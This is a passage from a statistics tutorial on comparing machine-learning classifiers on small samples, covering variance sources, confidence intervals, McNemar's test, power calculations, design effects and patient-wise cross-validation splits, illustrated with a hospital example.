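# Comparing Machine Learning Classifiers on Small Samples: Statistical Power and Variance

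## What is compared, and where the noise comes from

Comparing two classifiers means measuring how often each sorts cases into the right class, and judging whether the gap between them would persist on new cases. This is easy to judge with a million test cases, but with a hundred patients a gap of several points may be luck. Small samples are common. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that, among the most popular fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples. Some medical imaging datasets have as few as 30. Researchers who build detectors for deception or misuse by AI systems often have only a handful of examples to train on.

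### Basic terms

A classifier is a function that assigns each case to one of several classes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". A learning procedure produces the classifier from a training set, a collection of cases labelled with their correct classes. The test set is a separate collection not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right.

Many classifiers give each case a score instead of just a class. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the cases. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. With 20 sick and 80 healthy patients, there are 1,600 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. A classifier that scores the sick patient higher in 1,280 of those pairs, with no ties, has an AUROC of 0.80.

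When there is too little data to hold out a separate test set, researchers often use K-fold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into K equal parts, called folds, train on all but one, and test on the one left out. They repeat this until every fold has served once as the test set, then average the K results.

Any figure computed from a sample is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of valid uses over the long run. The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that two classifiers or two procedures are equally accurate. The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test hold. By convention, researchers declare a difference when the P value is 0.05 or less. The type I error rate is how often a test declares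 a difference when there is none, and power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a stated size.

Power matters in small studies because a low-powered test will usually miss a real difference. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists reading P > 0.05 as "no difference" among the common misinterpretations. Data that give P > 0.05 would be unsurprising if there were no difference, but also under many other hypotheses, including some in which the difference is large.

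### Two questions that call for different evidence

"Is A better than B?" can refer to two trained classifiers or to two learning procedures. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds a trained classifier into it, so it needs the most accurate one it can find. A company that sells an email program with a junk-mail filter has to choose a learning procedure, because the filter retrains on the messages that each user flags. It needs the procedure that will do this best for users it doesn't know.

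For the blood-cell instrument, training is finished before the comparison begins. One classifier may be better because of a lucky training set, but the customer gets that same classifier, so the comparison only requires testing both instruments on new cells. For the junk-mail filter, a single trained classifier is just one example of what the training procedure can produce, so a fair comparison requires training more than once.

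A small dataset blurs the distinction between a classifier and the procedure that produced it, because it leaves no cases for a separate test. Dietterich described the usual solution, in which researchers find out which procedure tends to produce the more accurate classifiers from training sets of about this size, then adopt the classifier it produces from their own data. This is reasonable, but the evidence concerns the procedure rather than that particular classifier.

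Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved how wide the gap can be in one setting, linear regression by ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise of constant variance. There the fitted model's true error depends only on its estimated coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted outcomes. Classical theory shows that coefficients and residuals are independent once the input features are fixed. So among models fitted to the same inputs, the more accurate ones get no better cross-validation scores, on average, than the less accurate ones. Cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets. Bates and colleagues think this average may interest a researcher comparing methods, while somebody deploying a specific model mostly wants that model's error. The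 proof does not extend to classifiers, though earlier researchers had already noticed that cross-validation only weakly tracks the error of the particular model being evaluated.

The two questions can have opposite answers. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews, and repeated this 50 times with fresh data. BERT had slightly higher mean accuracy, but when they compared the models on a single split of the data into training and test sets, XLM-RoBERTa came out ahead in roughly 70% to 85% of runs. Its mean was lower because it occasionally failed to learn. Somebody who trains once and can recognise a failed run might reasonably choose XLM-RoBERTa. For a filter that retrains unattended on thousands of machines, the mean is the better guide. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay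 and colleagues (2021) propose a criterion closer to the first user's needs, which prefers A only if the probability that it beats B in a single run is high enough. A claim that one procedure is better should therefore specify whether it means better on average or better most of the time.

### Three sources of variance

A classifier's measured accuracy varies with the test cases, the training cases, and the random seed used in training. Dietterich lists these three sources of variation and adds wrong labels as a fourth. If a fixed fraction of the test cases have random wrong labels, no procedure can bring its error below that fraction. Label errors are part of the test and training data, so they are counted here under the first two sources.

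The noise from the test cases is the easiest to calculate. If a classifier has a true accuracy of p and the n test cases are independent, the number it gets right follows a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 75% and 100 patients, this is 4.3 percentage points, so about 95% of such test sets would give an accuracy between 67% and 83%. Bouthillier and colleagues checked the formula on three classification tasks by bootstrapping (drawing new datasets from the old one with replacement), and it matched the observed spread reasonably well. Two classifiers tested on the same patients share some of this noise, because a test set with many hard-to-classify patients lowers both scores. The spread of the difference between their accuracies therefore depends on how often they disagree.

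The same procedure builds a different classifier when it is trained on different patients. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted a model to predict death within 30 days in 500 heart-attack patients, 35 of whom died, then refitted it on 500 bootstrap samples of those patients. For one patient, whose risk the original model estimated at 0.2, the refitted models gave estimates from about 0 to 0.8. When they used all 40,830 patients in the database, the corresponding range was 0.15 to 0.25. The AUROC of the small-sample models varied little, with 95% of the values between 0.77 and 0.82. A measure computed over all patients can thus be stable while the predictions for an individual vary widely. The AUROC range is also somewhat optimistic, because Riley and colleagues scored every model on the original 500 patients, many of whom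 were in its training sample.

The remaining source of noise is the training procedure's own randomness. Training a neural network usually begins from random initial weights and takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and changed only the seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their networks mostly happened to suit those particular test images and were hardly better in general.

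Jordan explains this with a simple model. Let εᵢ be the share of training runs that misclassify test case i. If errors on different cases are independent from run to run, the variance of test accuracy between seeds is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value is 0.149. Only borderline cases, which some runs get right and others get wrong, contribute to this variation. If 20 of 100 test patients are borderline and each has an even chance of being classified correctly in any run, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points between seeds, even though every run is equally good on the population as a whole.

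Jordan found exceptions. Networks trained only briefly did differ in real quality from seed to seed, and so did a large version of BERT whose fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) is unstable. Variance was also large when test data came from a different distribution than training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a language-model project in which rerunning one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds produced a spread roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points for its 1,000-question benchmark. Independent errors on borderline cases cannot produce a spread larger than the sampling error, so if the two figures are on the same scale, those runs must have differed in real quality. Neither result carries over safely to other procedures, so researchers need to measure seed variance for the procedure they are using.

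Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much variance each source caused on five tasks, including image classification and the analysis of short texts. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each, and held the rest fixed. Resampling the data, which changes the training and test cases together, caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data. A researcher who changes only the seeds between training runs is therefore likely to miss most of the noise.

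### What each design exposes

The common ways of running a comparison differ in what they allow to change.

| Design | Test cases | Training cases | Procedure's own randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hold-out test of finished classifiers | Visible from the counts of right and wrong answers | Not visible | Not visible |
| Retraining with new seeds on the same split | No effect on the spread between runs | No effect on the spread between runs | Visible |
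| Fresh splits of the same data | Partly visible, mixed with training cases | Partly visible, mixed with test cases | Visible only in the mixture, if the seed changes too |

A hold-out test, in which researchers set some cases aside and test on them once, gives a complete answer about two trained classifiers if the test cases represent future ones. Because those classifiers are already fixed, the two blanks in the test's row matter only when researchers use the result to make a claim about training procedures. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, for example, reports a study based on one training run with unrecorded seeds. It notes that its counts of errors among withheld and issued predictions are exact for that one model. Repeating the training with different seeds would have shown whether similarly trained classifiers reliably behave the same way.

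Retraining with new seeds captures only the variation between training runs. Eve and colleagues divide the error of a hold-out estimate into two parts. The first comes from which cases landed in the test set, and any classifier trained on the same split would share it. The second is specific to the individual run. Averaging over ten seeds divides the variance of the second part by ten but does not change the first. A procedure with no internal randomness, such as ordinary logistic regression, gives the same result on every run.

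A new split changes both the training and the test cases. An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, applied one procedure to brain scans of 258 patients with meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, to separate low-grade from high-grade tumours. They randomly split the patients 1,000 times, each time using 70% for training and 30% for testing. The test AUROC was 0.667 in one split and 0.911 in another. An and colleagues chose those two as examples of badly matched training and test sets, so the standard deviation over all the splits, 0.045, is a fairer summary of the variation. It rose to 0.073 when they kept only half of the patients.

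The same two splits show why the sources of noise are hard to separate afterwards. In one, cross-validation inside the training set gave an AUROC of 0.882, but the test AUROC was 0.667. In the other, cross-validation gave only 0.709 and the test AUROC was 0.911. Because the pool of patients is fixed, a split that puts the easily classified patients in the training set leaves the hard ones for the test set.

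Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, distinguish variation between partitions of one dataset from variation between fresh datasets. Repeated splitting shows only the variation between partitions. If the 258 patients in the pool are unusual, all 1,000 splits are affected, and averaging more splits brings the estimate closer to a value that still depends on those patients (a later section gives the variance formula).

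### The running example

Suppose a hospital wants to choose between A and B, and each patient contributes one independent case. The comparison comes in two versions.

In version 1, A and B are trained classifiers. The hospital tests both on the same 100 new patients, none of whom took part in training, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 64 | 14 | 78 |
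| **A wrong** | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| **Total** | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Classifier A has an accuracy of 78% and classifier B has an accuracy of 72%, a difference of 6 percentage points. The classifiers differ on 22 patients, called the discordant cases. Only A is right on 14 of them, and only B is right on the other 8.

In version 2, A and B are learning procedures, and the hospital has 100 patients in total for training and testing. It runs 10-fold cross-validation, training each procedure ten times on 90 patients and testing each resulting classifier on the 10 left out. Within a fold, each patient accounts for 10 points of accuracy. Averaged over the ten folds, A is again 6 points ahead, or six more correct answers out of 100.

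This time, the predictions come from twenty classifiers, ten for each procedure, and the hospital would install none of them. It would retrain the winning procedure on all 100 patients, assuming that the ten extra patients do not change which procedure is better. The ten training runs for each procedure are also not independent, because any two of their training sets share 80 patients.

For version 1, the hospital needs to know whether A's lead of 14 to 8 among the discordant cases is good evidence that A will do better on the next patients. For version 2, it needs to know whether a mean lead of 6 points across ten training runs on overlapping data is good evidence that procedure A would beat procedure B on another 100 patients.

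## How many independent examples a comparison needs

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for the spread of a measured accuracy assumes that the n test cases are independent, but the rows of a dataset often aren't. One patient may supply fifty recordings, one eye examination may produce several images, and an AI agent may attempt many variations of one task (covered in a later section). In the running example, each patient supplies one case, so 100 rows are 100 independent units. In other datasets, researchers have to work out the number of independent units before they run a statistical test.

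### Rows and patients

Suppose each of N patients supplies m recordings, and a classifier labels each recording correctly or incorrectly. Let r be the correlation between the results on two recordings from the same patient. If r is 0, a patient's recordings are as informative as recordings from different people. If r is 1, the classifier gets all of a patient's recordings right or all of them wrong, so every recording after the first is redundant.

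If one result has variance σ², the average over one patient's m recordings has variance (σ²/m)(1 + (m − 1)r), and averaging over N patients divides this by N. With n = Nm independent recordings the variance would be σ²/n. The n correlated recordings are therefore worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect.

With 20 patients, 50 recordings each, and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 recordings carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. If the measured accuracy is 78%, the correct margin of error is about ±10 points, but treating all the recordings as independent would give ±2.6. More recordings per patient would barely help, because n_eff can never exceed N/r, which is about 67 here. Adding just one patient with 50 recordings would also raise n_eff to about 67.

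The formula assumes that every patient supplies the same number of rows, which is rarely true of health records. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* describes the measurements in these records as irregular and inconsistent, within and between individuals. When the numbers differ, m becomes the sum of the squared row counts divided by the total number of rows. If one of the 20 patients supplies 525 recordings and the others supply 25 each, the same 1,000 recordings have an effective size of only about 12, because one patient dominates the average. Averaging within each patient and then across patients raises the effective size to about 61.

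Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision is lost when problems share a template, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths question from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored one small language model on them. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When ten templates supplied ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to only 13 independent ones, and the standard deviation should have grown by a factor of 2.8. It grew by a factor of 3.5. The formula's prediction was too low because the draws with one problem per template used up a large share of the available templates, which made their scores vary less. With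 a correction for this, the formula predicted a factor of 3.49, and the factor measured on held-out questions was 3.52.

Correcting for correlation afterward is difficult when there are few units. In Qiu's ten-template draws, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%, which is still too low, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Coverage reached 93% when the ordinary intervals were widened using an estimate of r from separate pilot data. That estimate has to come from similar data, because the correlation varies between datasets. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical correlation within a repository was only about 0.03.

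When comparing two classifiers, the relevant r is the within-patient correlation of the difference between the two classifiers' results. This can be much smaller than the correlation for either classifier alone. For example, if a noisy sensor makes all of one patient's recordings hard to classify, both classifiers are less accurate on them and the difference hardly changes. But if A is better only for patients with a certain form of the disease, the differences cluster by patient and the correlation stays high.

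### Splitting by patient

Repeated rows also cause problems when researchers split data into training and test sets. If they assign recordings at random, most patients end up in both sets, and the classifier can score well on the test set by recognising patients who were in the training data.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four people and one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed alone is a poor guide to who is ill, so a classifier tested on new people would be right about half the time. But if each person supplies ten recordings and the researchers split the data by recording, the training set will contain recordings with exactly the same speed and diagnosis as nearly every test recording.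 Accuracy rises to 100%, although the classifier has learned only to tell the four people apart.

The alternative is subject-wise splitting, which puts all of a person's rows on the same side. Saeb and colleagues compared the two methods on smartphone sensor data from 30 people performing six activities, such as walking and sitting. The data had 10,299 rows of 2.56 seconds each. When they split by row, the classifier's error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they split by person, the error was 27% with two people and two folds, 9% with 30 people and two folds, and about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. With row-wise splitting, the classifier could learn how a particular person walks and use that on the same person's test rows, although identity alone did not reveal the label because everyone performed all the activities.

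In simulated data on patients and healthy people, where the true error on new people could be measured, subject-wise splitting estimated that error closely, while splitting by row greatly underestimated it. The gap was largest with few people and shrank as more were added, because individuals became harder to recognise.

The mistake was common in published work. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and 28 of them had split by row. The median reported error was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in the papers that split by person. The two groups studied different problems, so the splitting may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the same direction as in the experiments.

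A leak does not always inflate the result by much. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned image classifiers on 2,064 retinal scans from 820 patients. With a split by image, about 77% of the test images would have come from patients who also had images in the training set, but switching to a split by patient changed the main accuracy measures by less than the spread between training runs. The dataset had many patients, with an average of only 2.5 images each, and in Saeb and colleagues' simulation the gap between the two splits was also smaller with more people. A bias smaller than the spread between runs can still matter when two classifiers are a few points apart, and the only way to measure it is to try both splits.

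Little (2017) argued in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues, that subject-wise splitting leaves an important problem unfixed. The split changes only how the classifier's performance is measured. A classifier trained on a few patients may still learn to recognize them instead of their disease, and a subject-wise test only reveals that it fails on new people.

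How to split the data depends on how people will use the classifier. Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting by person if it will diagnose new patients, by time if it will follow patients already in its training data, and by site if it will be used at other hospitals. Chen and Delorme (2025) also chose their split deliberately in *Adaptive Split-MMD Training for Small-Sample Cross-Dataset P300 EEG Classification*. They trained classifiers to detect the P300, a brain response to rare target stimuli, from scalp recordings. Their small dataset had 40 people with ten trials each, five with the rare stimulus and five without, and a larger dataset supplied extra training data. On one of two datasets, their new training method reached 66% accuracy, against 59% for pooling the two sources (p = 0.003).

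Chen and Delorme tested that difference with a corrected t-test that allows for overlap between training sets (a later section explains it). They split by trial, so every fold contained trials from all 40 people, as they state in the methods and the limitations. Because each person supplied equal numbers of both classes, recognising a person did not help a classifier guess the label, but the classifier could still fit the particular shape of that person's brain response. The result supports a claim about new trials from known people, which would suit a device that each user calibrates with a few labelled trials. The corrected test does not extend the claim to new people, because none of the 25 runs tested a classifier on a new person.

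### An interval for one accuracy

After counting the independent units, a researcher can calculate a 95% confidence interval for a single classifier's accuracy. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors, giving p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured accuracy and n is the number of independent units. For classifier A, which classified 78 of 100 patients correctly, the interval is 69.9% to 86.1%.

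The method relies on the central limit theorem, which makes the distribution of an average approximately normal in large samples. With few cases, it can give absurd results. If a classifier gets 20 of 20 cases right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. With 19 of 20 right, the interval's upper end is 104.6%.

The errors are less visible in ordinary cases but still present. The standard error is largest for an accuracy of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, and the textbook method calculates it from the measured accuracy. When a good classifier has a lucky test set, its measured accuracy is too high and its estimated standard error is too small, so the interval is centred too high and is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the effect by simulation. They drew true accuracies uniformly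 between 0 and 1, generated test results from them, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 test cases, nominal 95% intervals from the textbook method contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer cases they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy. It keeps every value θ for which the measured accuracy lies within z standard errors, that is, for which |p̂ − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

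[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 78 of 100, this gives 68.9% to 85.0%. The interval extends further below 78% than above it because the formula shifts its centre towards 50%. For 20 of 20, it gives 84% to 100%.

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses no normal approximation. Its lower end is the accuracy at which 78 or more correct answers would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the accuracy at which 78 or fewer would. For classifier A, it runs from about 68.6% to 85.7%. Its coverage is at least 95% and usually higher, so it is wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. Here, the Bayesian interval also runs from about 69% to 85%.

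With 78 of 100 cases correct, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by about one percentage point, far less than the interval's width of 16 points. The choice matters more with 20 cases or with accuracies near 100%. None of these formulas corrects for repeated rows, so treating 1,000 recordings from 20 patients as independent gives a falsely narrow interval. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in correlated groups. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

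### Choosing a sample size by precision

A researcher planning a study can choose the width of the interval first and then solve this calculation for the number of patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) sets out such a method for external validation, which means testing an existing prediction model on data not used to develop it.

Accuracy is rarely the only concern in these studies. A doctor who reads that a patient has a 10% risk also needs that figure to be about right, which is called calibration. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of a model for deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, each with 100 patients of whom about 43 deteriorated. The model was perfectly calibrated by design, but among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 60% to 100% between studies.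 A single study of that size could easily make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

An older rule of thumb is to use at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for calibration curves. Riley and colleagues accept this as a starting point but object that precision also depends on the model and on how its predictions are distributed. In their method, the researcher specifies the expected share of patients with the outcome, the model's expected performance and the distribution of its predicted risks, usually from the original development study. The researcher then chooses a target width for the confidence interval of each performance measure, calculates the sample size each requires, and uses the largest.

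*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* reports the number of patients needed to evaluate the covid-19 model, assuming an outcome share of 43% and an AUROC of 0.77. An interval 0.1 wide for the AUROC requires 347 patients, 149 of whom deteriorate. An interval 0.22 wide for the ratio of observed to expected events requires 423. An interval 0.3 wide for the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when predicted risks are too extreme, requires 949, so the study needs at least that many patients to meet all three targets. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with 100 patients the AUROC interval would be about 0.19 wide.

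These numbers do not depend on the model's complexity. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* points out that a validation study does not have to estimate how the predictors relate to the outcome, so a regression formula and a large neural network with the same performance need the same number of patients. The calculation does depend on the assumed performance, which comes from earlier and often small studies. Riley and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with other plausible values, such as an AUROC 0.05 higher or lower.

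### Comparing two classifiers on the same patients

The hospital cannot answer its question in version 1 from separate intervals for A and B, even if they are precise. The Wilson interval is 69% to 85% for A and 63% to 80% for B. These intervals overlap, but the classifiers' true accuracies could still differ, and comparing the intervals ignores that both classifiers were tested on the same patients.

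Patients whom both classifiers got right, or both got wrong, affect the two accuracies equally, so they don't contribute to the difference. The whole 6-point gap comes from the 22 discordant cases, of which A got 14 right and B got the other 8.

If A and B are equally accurate on the whole population, a randomly chosen discordant patient is equally likely to favour either one. The number favouring A among 22 then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test uses this distribution to measure how unusual the observed split is. The probability of 14 or more heads is 600,370/4,194,304, or 0.143. A split at least this uneven in B's favour is equally likely, so the two-sided P value is twice that, about 0.29.

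In larger samples, researchers often use a normal approximation. If b patients favour A and c favour B, the test compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here the statistic is 36/22 = 1.64 and P is about 0.20. The exact test tends to give P values that are slightly too large, and the approximation is less reliable with few discordant cases, but neither P value is close to 0.05.

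An interval for the difference is more informative than either P value. Each patient contributes +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is √(0.22 − 0.06²)/√100, or 4.7 points, so the approximate 95% interval runs from −3 to +15 points. The data are compatible with anything from B being slightly better to A being much better. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, intervals of this type were too narrow in small paired samples, so the true uncertainty may be a little larger.

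Testing A and B on two separate groups of 100 patients would have raised the standard error to 6.1 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 172 patients in each group.

McNemar's test in this form suits version 1 only. A later section covers tests for the cross-validated scores of version 2.

### Power and the smallest detectable difference

Before collecting data, the hospital can calculate the chance that McNemar's test would detect a real difference. Let δ be the true difference in accuracy and ψ the share of patients on whom the classifiers disagree. The ±1 scores described above have a mean of δ and a variance of ψ − δ². If the classifiers were equally accurate the variance would be ψ, so the test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds about 1.96√(ψ/n). The probability of exceeding that threshold in the right direction is

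power ≈ Φ[(δ√n − 1.96√ψ) / √(ψ − δ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For 80% power the expression in square brackets must equal 0.84, and solving for n gives

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ².

With ψ = 0.22 and a true difference of 6 points, the power at n = 100 is about 25%, so about three out of four such studies would miss the difference. For 80% power, the hospital would need about 480 patients, or slightly more if it planned to use the exact test.

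The table applies the same formulas to other sample sizes, keeping disagreement at 22% of patients. The detectable differences are rounded to the nearest half point.

| Patients | Power if the true difference is 6 points | Smallest true difference detectable with 80% power | Smallest observed gap that is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 18 points | 13.0 points |
| 100 | 25% | 13 points | 9.2 points |
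| 200 | 44% | 9 points | 6.5 points |
| 300 | 60% | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 500 | 82% | 6 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4 points | 2.9 points |

With 50 patients, A would have to be correct in about 20 of every 22 disagreements. Such one-sided results are rare when both classifiers are reasonable, so a comparison of that size can usually detect only a gross failure.

The required number also depends heavily on how often the classifiers disagree. For the same 6-point difference, about 215 patients are enough if they disagree on 10% of cases, but about 870 are needed if they disagree on 40%. Two versions of one classifier usually disagree less often than two unrelated designs, so comparing them takes fewer patients for the same gap in accuracy.

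If each patient supplies several recordings, the design effect multiplies the number of recordings needed. For example, if the within-patient correlation of the differences is 0.3 and each patient supplies five recordings, the design effect is 2.2 and the study needs about 1,050 recordings from 210 patients. Even with unlimited recordings per patient, it would need about 143 patients.

The formulas need values for δ and ψ before the study begins. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) suggest estimating the level of agreement from validation data or from earlier pairs of systems. For tests without a convenient formula, they suggest simulating thousands of datasets with the assumed difference and agreement, running the planned test on each, and estimating power as the share that give a significant result in the right direction. They warn against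 calculating a finished experiment's power from its observed difference. For the hospital, δ should be the smallest improvement that would justify choosing A, regardless of the 6 points observed in the trial.

Card and colleagues applied these methods to language-processing research from the period when BERT and its successors led the rankings, including results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The smallest GLUE test set, WNLI, had 147 examples, and they estimated that a new system would have to beat the leader by 5.3 points for 80% power. Papers claiming a record on WNLI reported an average improvement of 1.7 points. MRPC, with 1,725 examples, required a difference of 1.6 points, and the average reported improvement was 0.6. Only the larger sets, such as MNLI with almost 10,000 examples, were big enough for researchers to reliably detect the improvements they were reporting.

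Most of those papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues had to estimate how often the systems disagreed. They concluded that about half of the reported improvements would have been significant, and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. These estimates come from regressions fitted to a limited number of published results, so they describe the field as a whole better than any particular paper.

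### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the differences that a study finds. With 100 patients and 22% disagreement, an observed gap must be at least 9.2 points to be significant. If the true difference is 6 points, every significant result in A's favour overstates it by at least half. The exact test requires a larger gap of 12 points, which is a split of 17 to 5 among the 22 discordant cases.

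The average exaggeration is larger than the minimum. Under the normal approximation, observed gaps in repeated studies would scatter around 6 points with a standard deviation of 4.7. The quarter of studies that reach significance would show an average gap of 12 points, twice the true difference. Statisticians call this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error. A type S (sign) error occurs when a significant result favours the worse classifier. Here, well under 1% of significant results would be type S errors, but the share rises as the true difference approaches zero.

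The exaggeration occurs even when every study is honest and correctly analysed, if readers see only the significant ones. Journals and researchers who favour positive findings therefore fill the literature with differences that shrink when somebody repeats the comparison on more patients. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in studies where people rated computer-generated text. Most of these studies used 100 items or fewer. The smaller studies reported slightly larger effects, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

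A larger sample reduces the exaggeration because more of the possible results are significant. With 480 patients, a gap of 4.2 points is enough for significance, and if the true difference were 6 points, the significant results would average about 6.7.

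## Splitting the data and repeating cross-validation

In version 2 of the running example, the hospital has 100 patients and can't expect to get more. Each patient it holds back for testing is one fewer to train on. Researchers can split the data in several ways, most of which involve training each procedure many times.

### Ways to divide 100 patients

The simplest split is a single hold-out set, with 80 patients for training and the other 20 for testing. This takes one training run per procedure, but testing on only 20 patients gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 75%, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 9.7 percentage points.

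In the running example, 10-fold cross-validation tests each classifier on every patient once, with 90 patients in each training set. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each patient a separate fold, so each training set has 99 patients. In repeated K-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the patients into new folds and repeats the whole procedure.

The researcher can also draw a new random test set each time, which is called repeated random splits or Monte Carlo cross-validation. The number of splits then doesn't depend on the size of the test set, but how often each patient is in a test set varies by chance. After five random splits with 20% test sets, about a third of the patients have not been in any test set.

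| Scheme | Training runs per procedure | Patients in each training set | Times each patient is in a test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20% hold-out set | 1 | 80 | Once for 20 patients, never for the rest |
| 10-fold | 10 | 90 | Once |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 99 | Once |
| 10-fold, repeated ten times | 100 | 90 | Ten times |
| 50 random splits, 20% test sets | 50 | 80 | Ten times on average |

The counts assume fixed settings. Tuning inside each training set, which a later section covers, multiplies them. In every scheme, all of a patient's rows must stay on the same side of each split.

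Each scheme measures classifiers trained on fewer than 100 patients, so its accuracy estimates tend to be slightly low. This bias is larger when the procedure improves faster with more data. In *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012) trained a decision tree to recognise letters, and its accuracy rose from 45% with 200 training examples to 61% with 1,000. On a dataset of mushrooms, the same procedure's accuracy rose only from 98.6% to 99.1%. Training on 80% of the data would therefore make the letter classifier look worse than it is but hardly change the estimate for the mushroom classifier. Repeating the splits does not reduce this bias, because every repeat trains on the same number of cases.

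The bias matters in a comparison if one procedure needs more data than the other. Eve and colleagues trained several neural networks to detect cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. With 24 training images, DenseNet121 was on average 2.6 points more accurate than MobileNetV2, but with 240 images MobileNetV2 was 0.9 points ahead. A scheme with small training sets can therefore favour a procedure that would be less accurate than its rival once the hospital trained both on all the patients.

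More folds reduce the bias but do not always give a steadier estimate. As Vanwinckelen and Blockeel recount, Kohavi's 1995 comparison of the schemes found that variance rose with the number of folds. Kohavi recommended stratified 10-fold cross-validation, even for researchers who had the computing power for more folds. In leave-one-out, any two training sets share 98 of the 100 patients, so the classifiers are nearly identical and their mistakes do not average out. Baygin and colleagues describe this only as a common tendency, because the behaviour depends on the procedure and the data.

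### When stratifying helps

Stratifying means giving every fold the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients are sick. If the researcher randomly assigns all the patients to ten equal folds, each fold has about a 10% chance of containing no sick patients. The accuracy in such a fold reflects only how the classifier handles healthy patients, and the AUROC is undefined.

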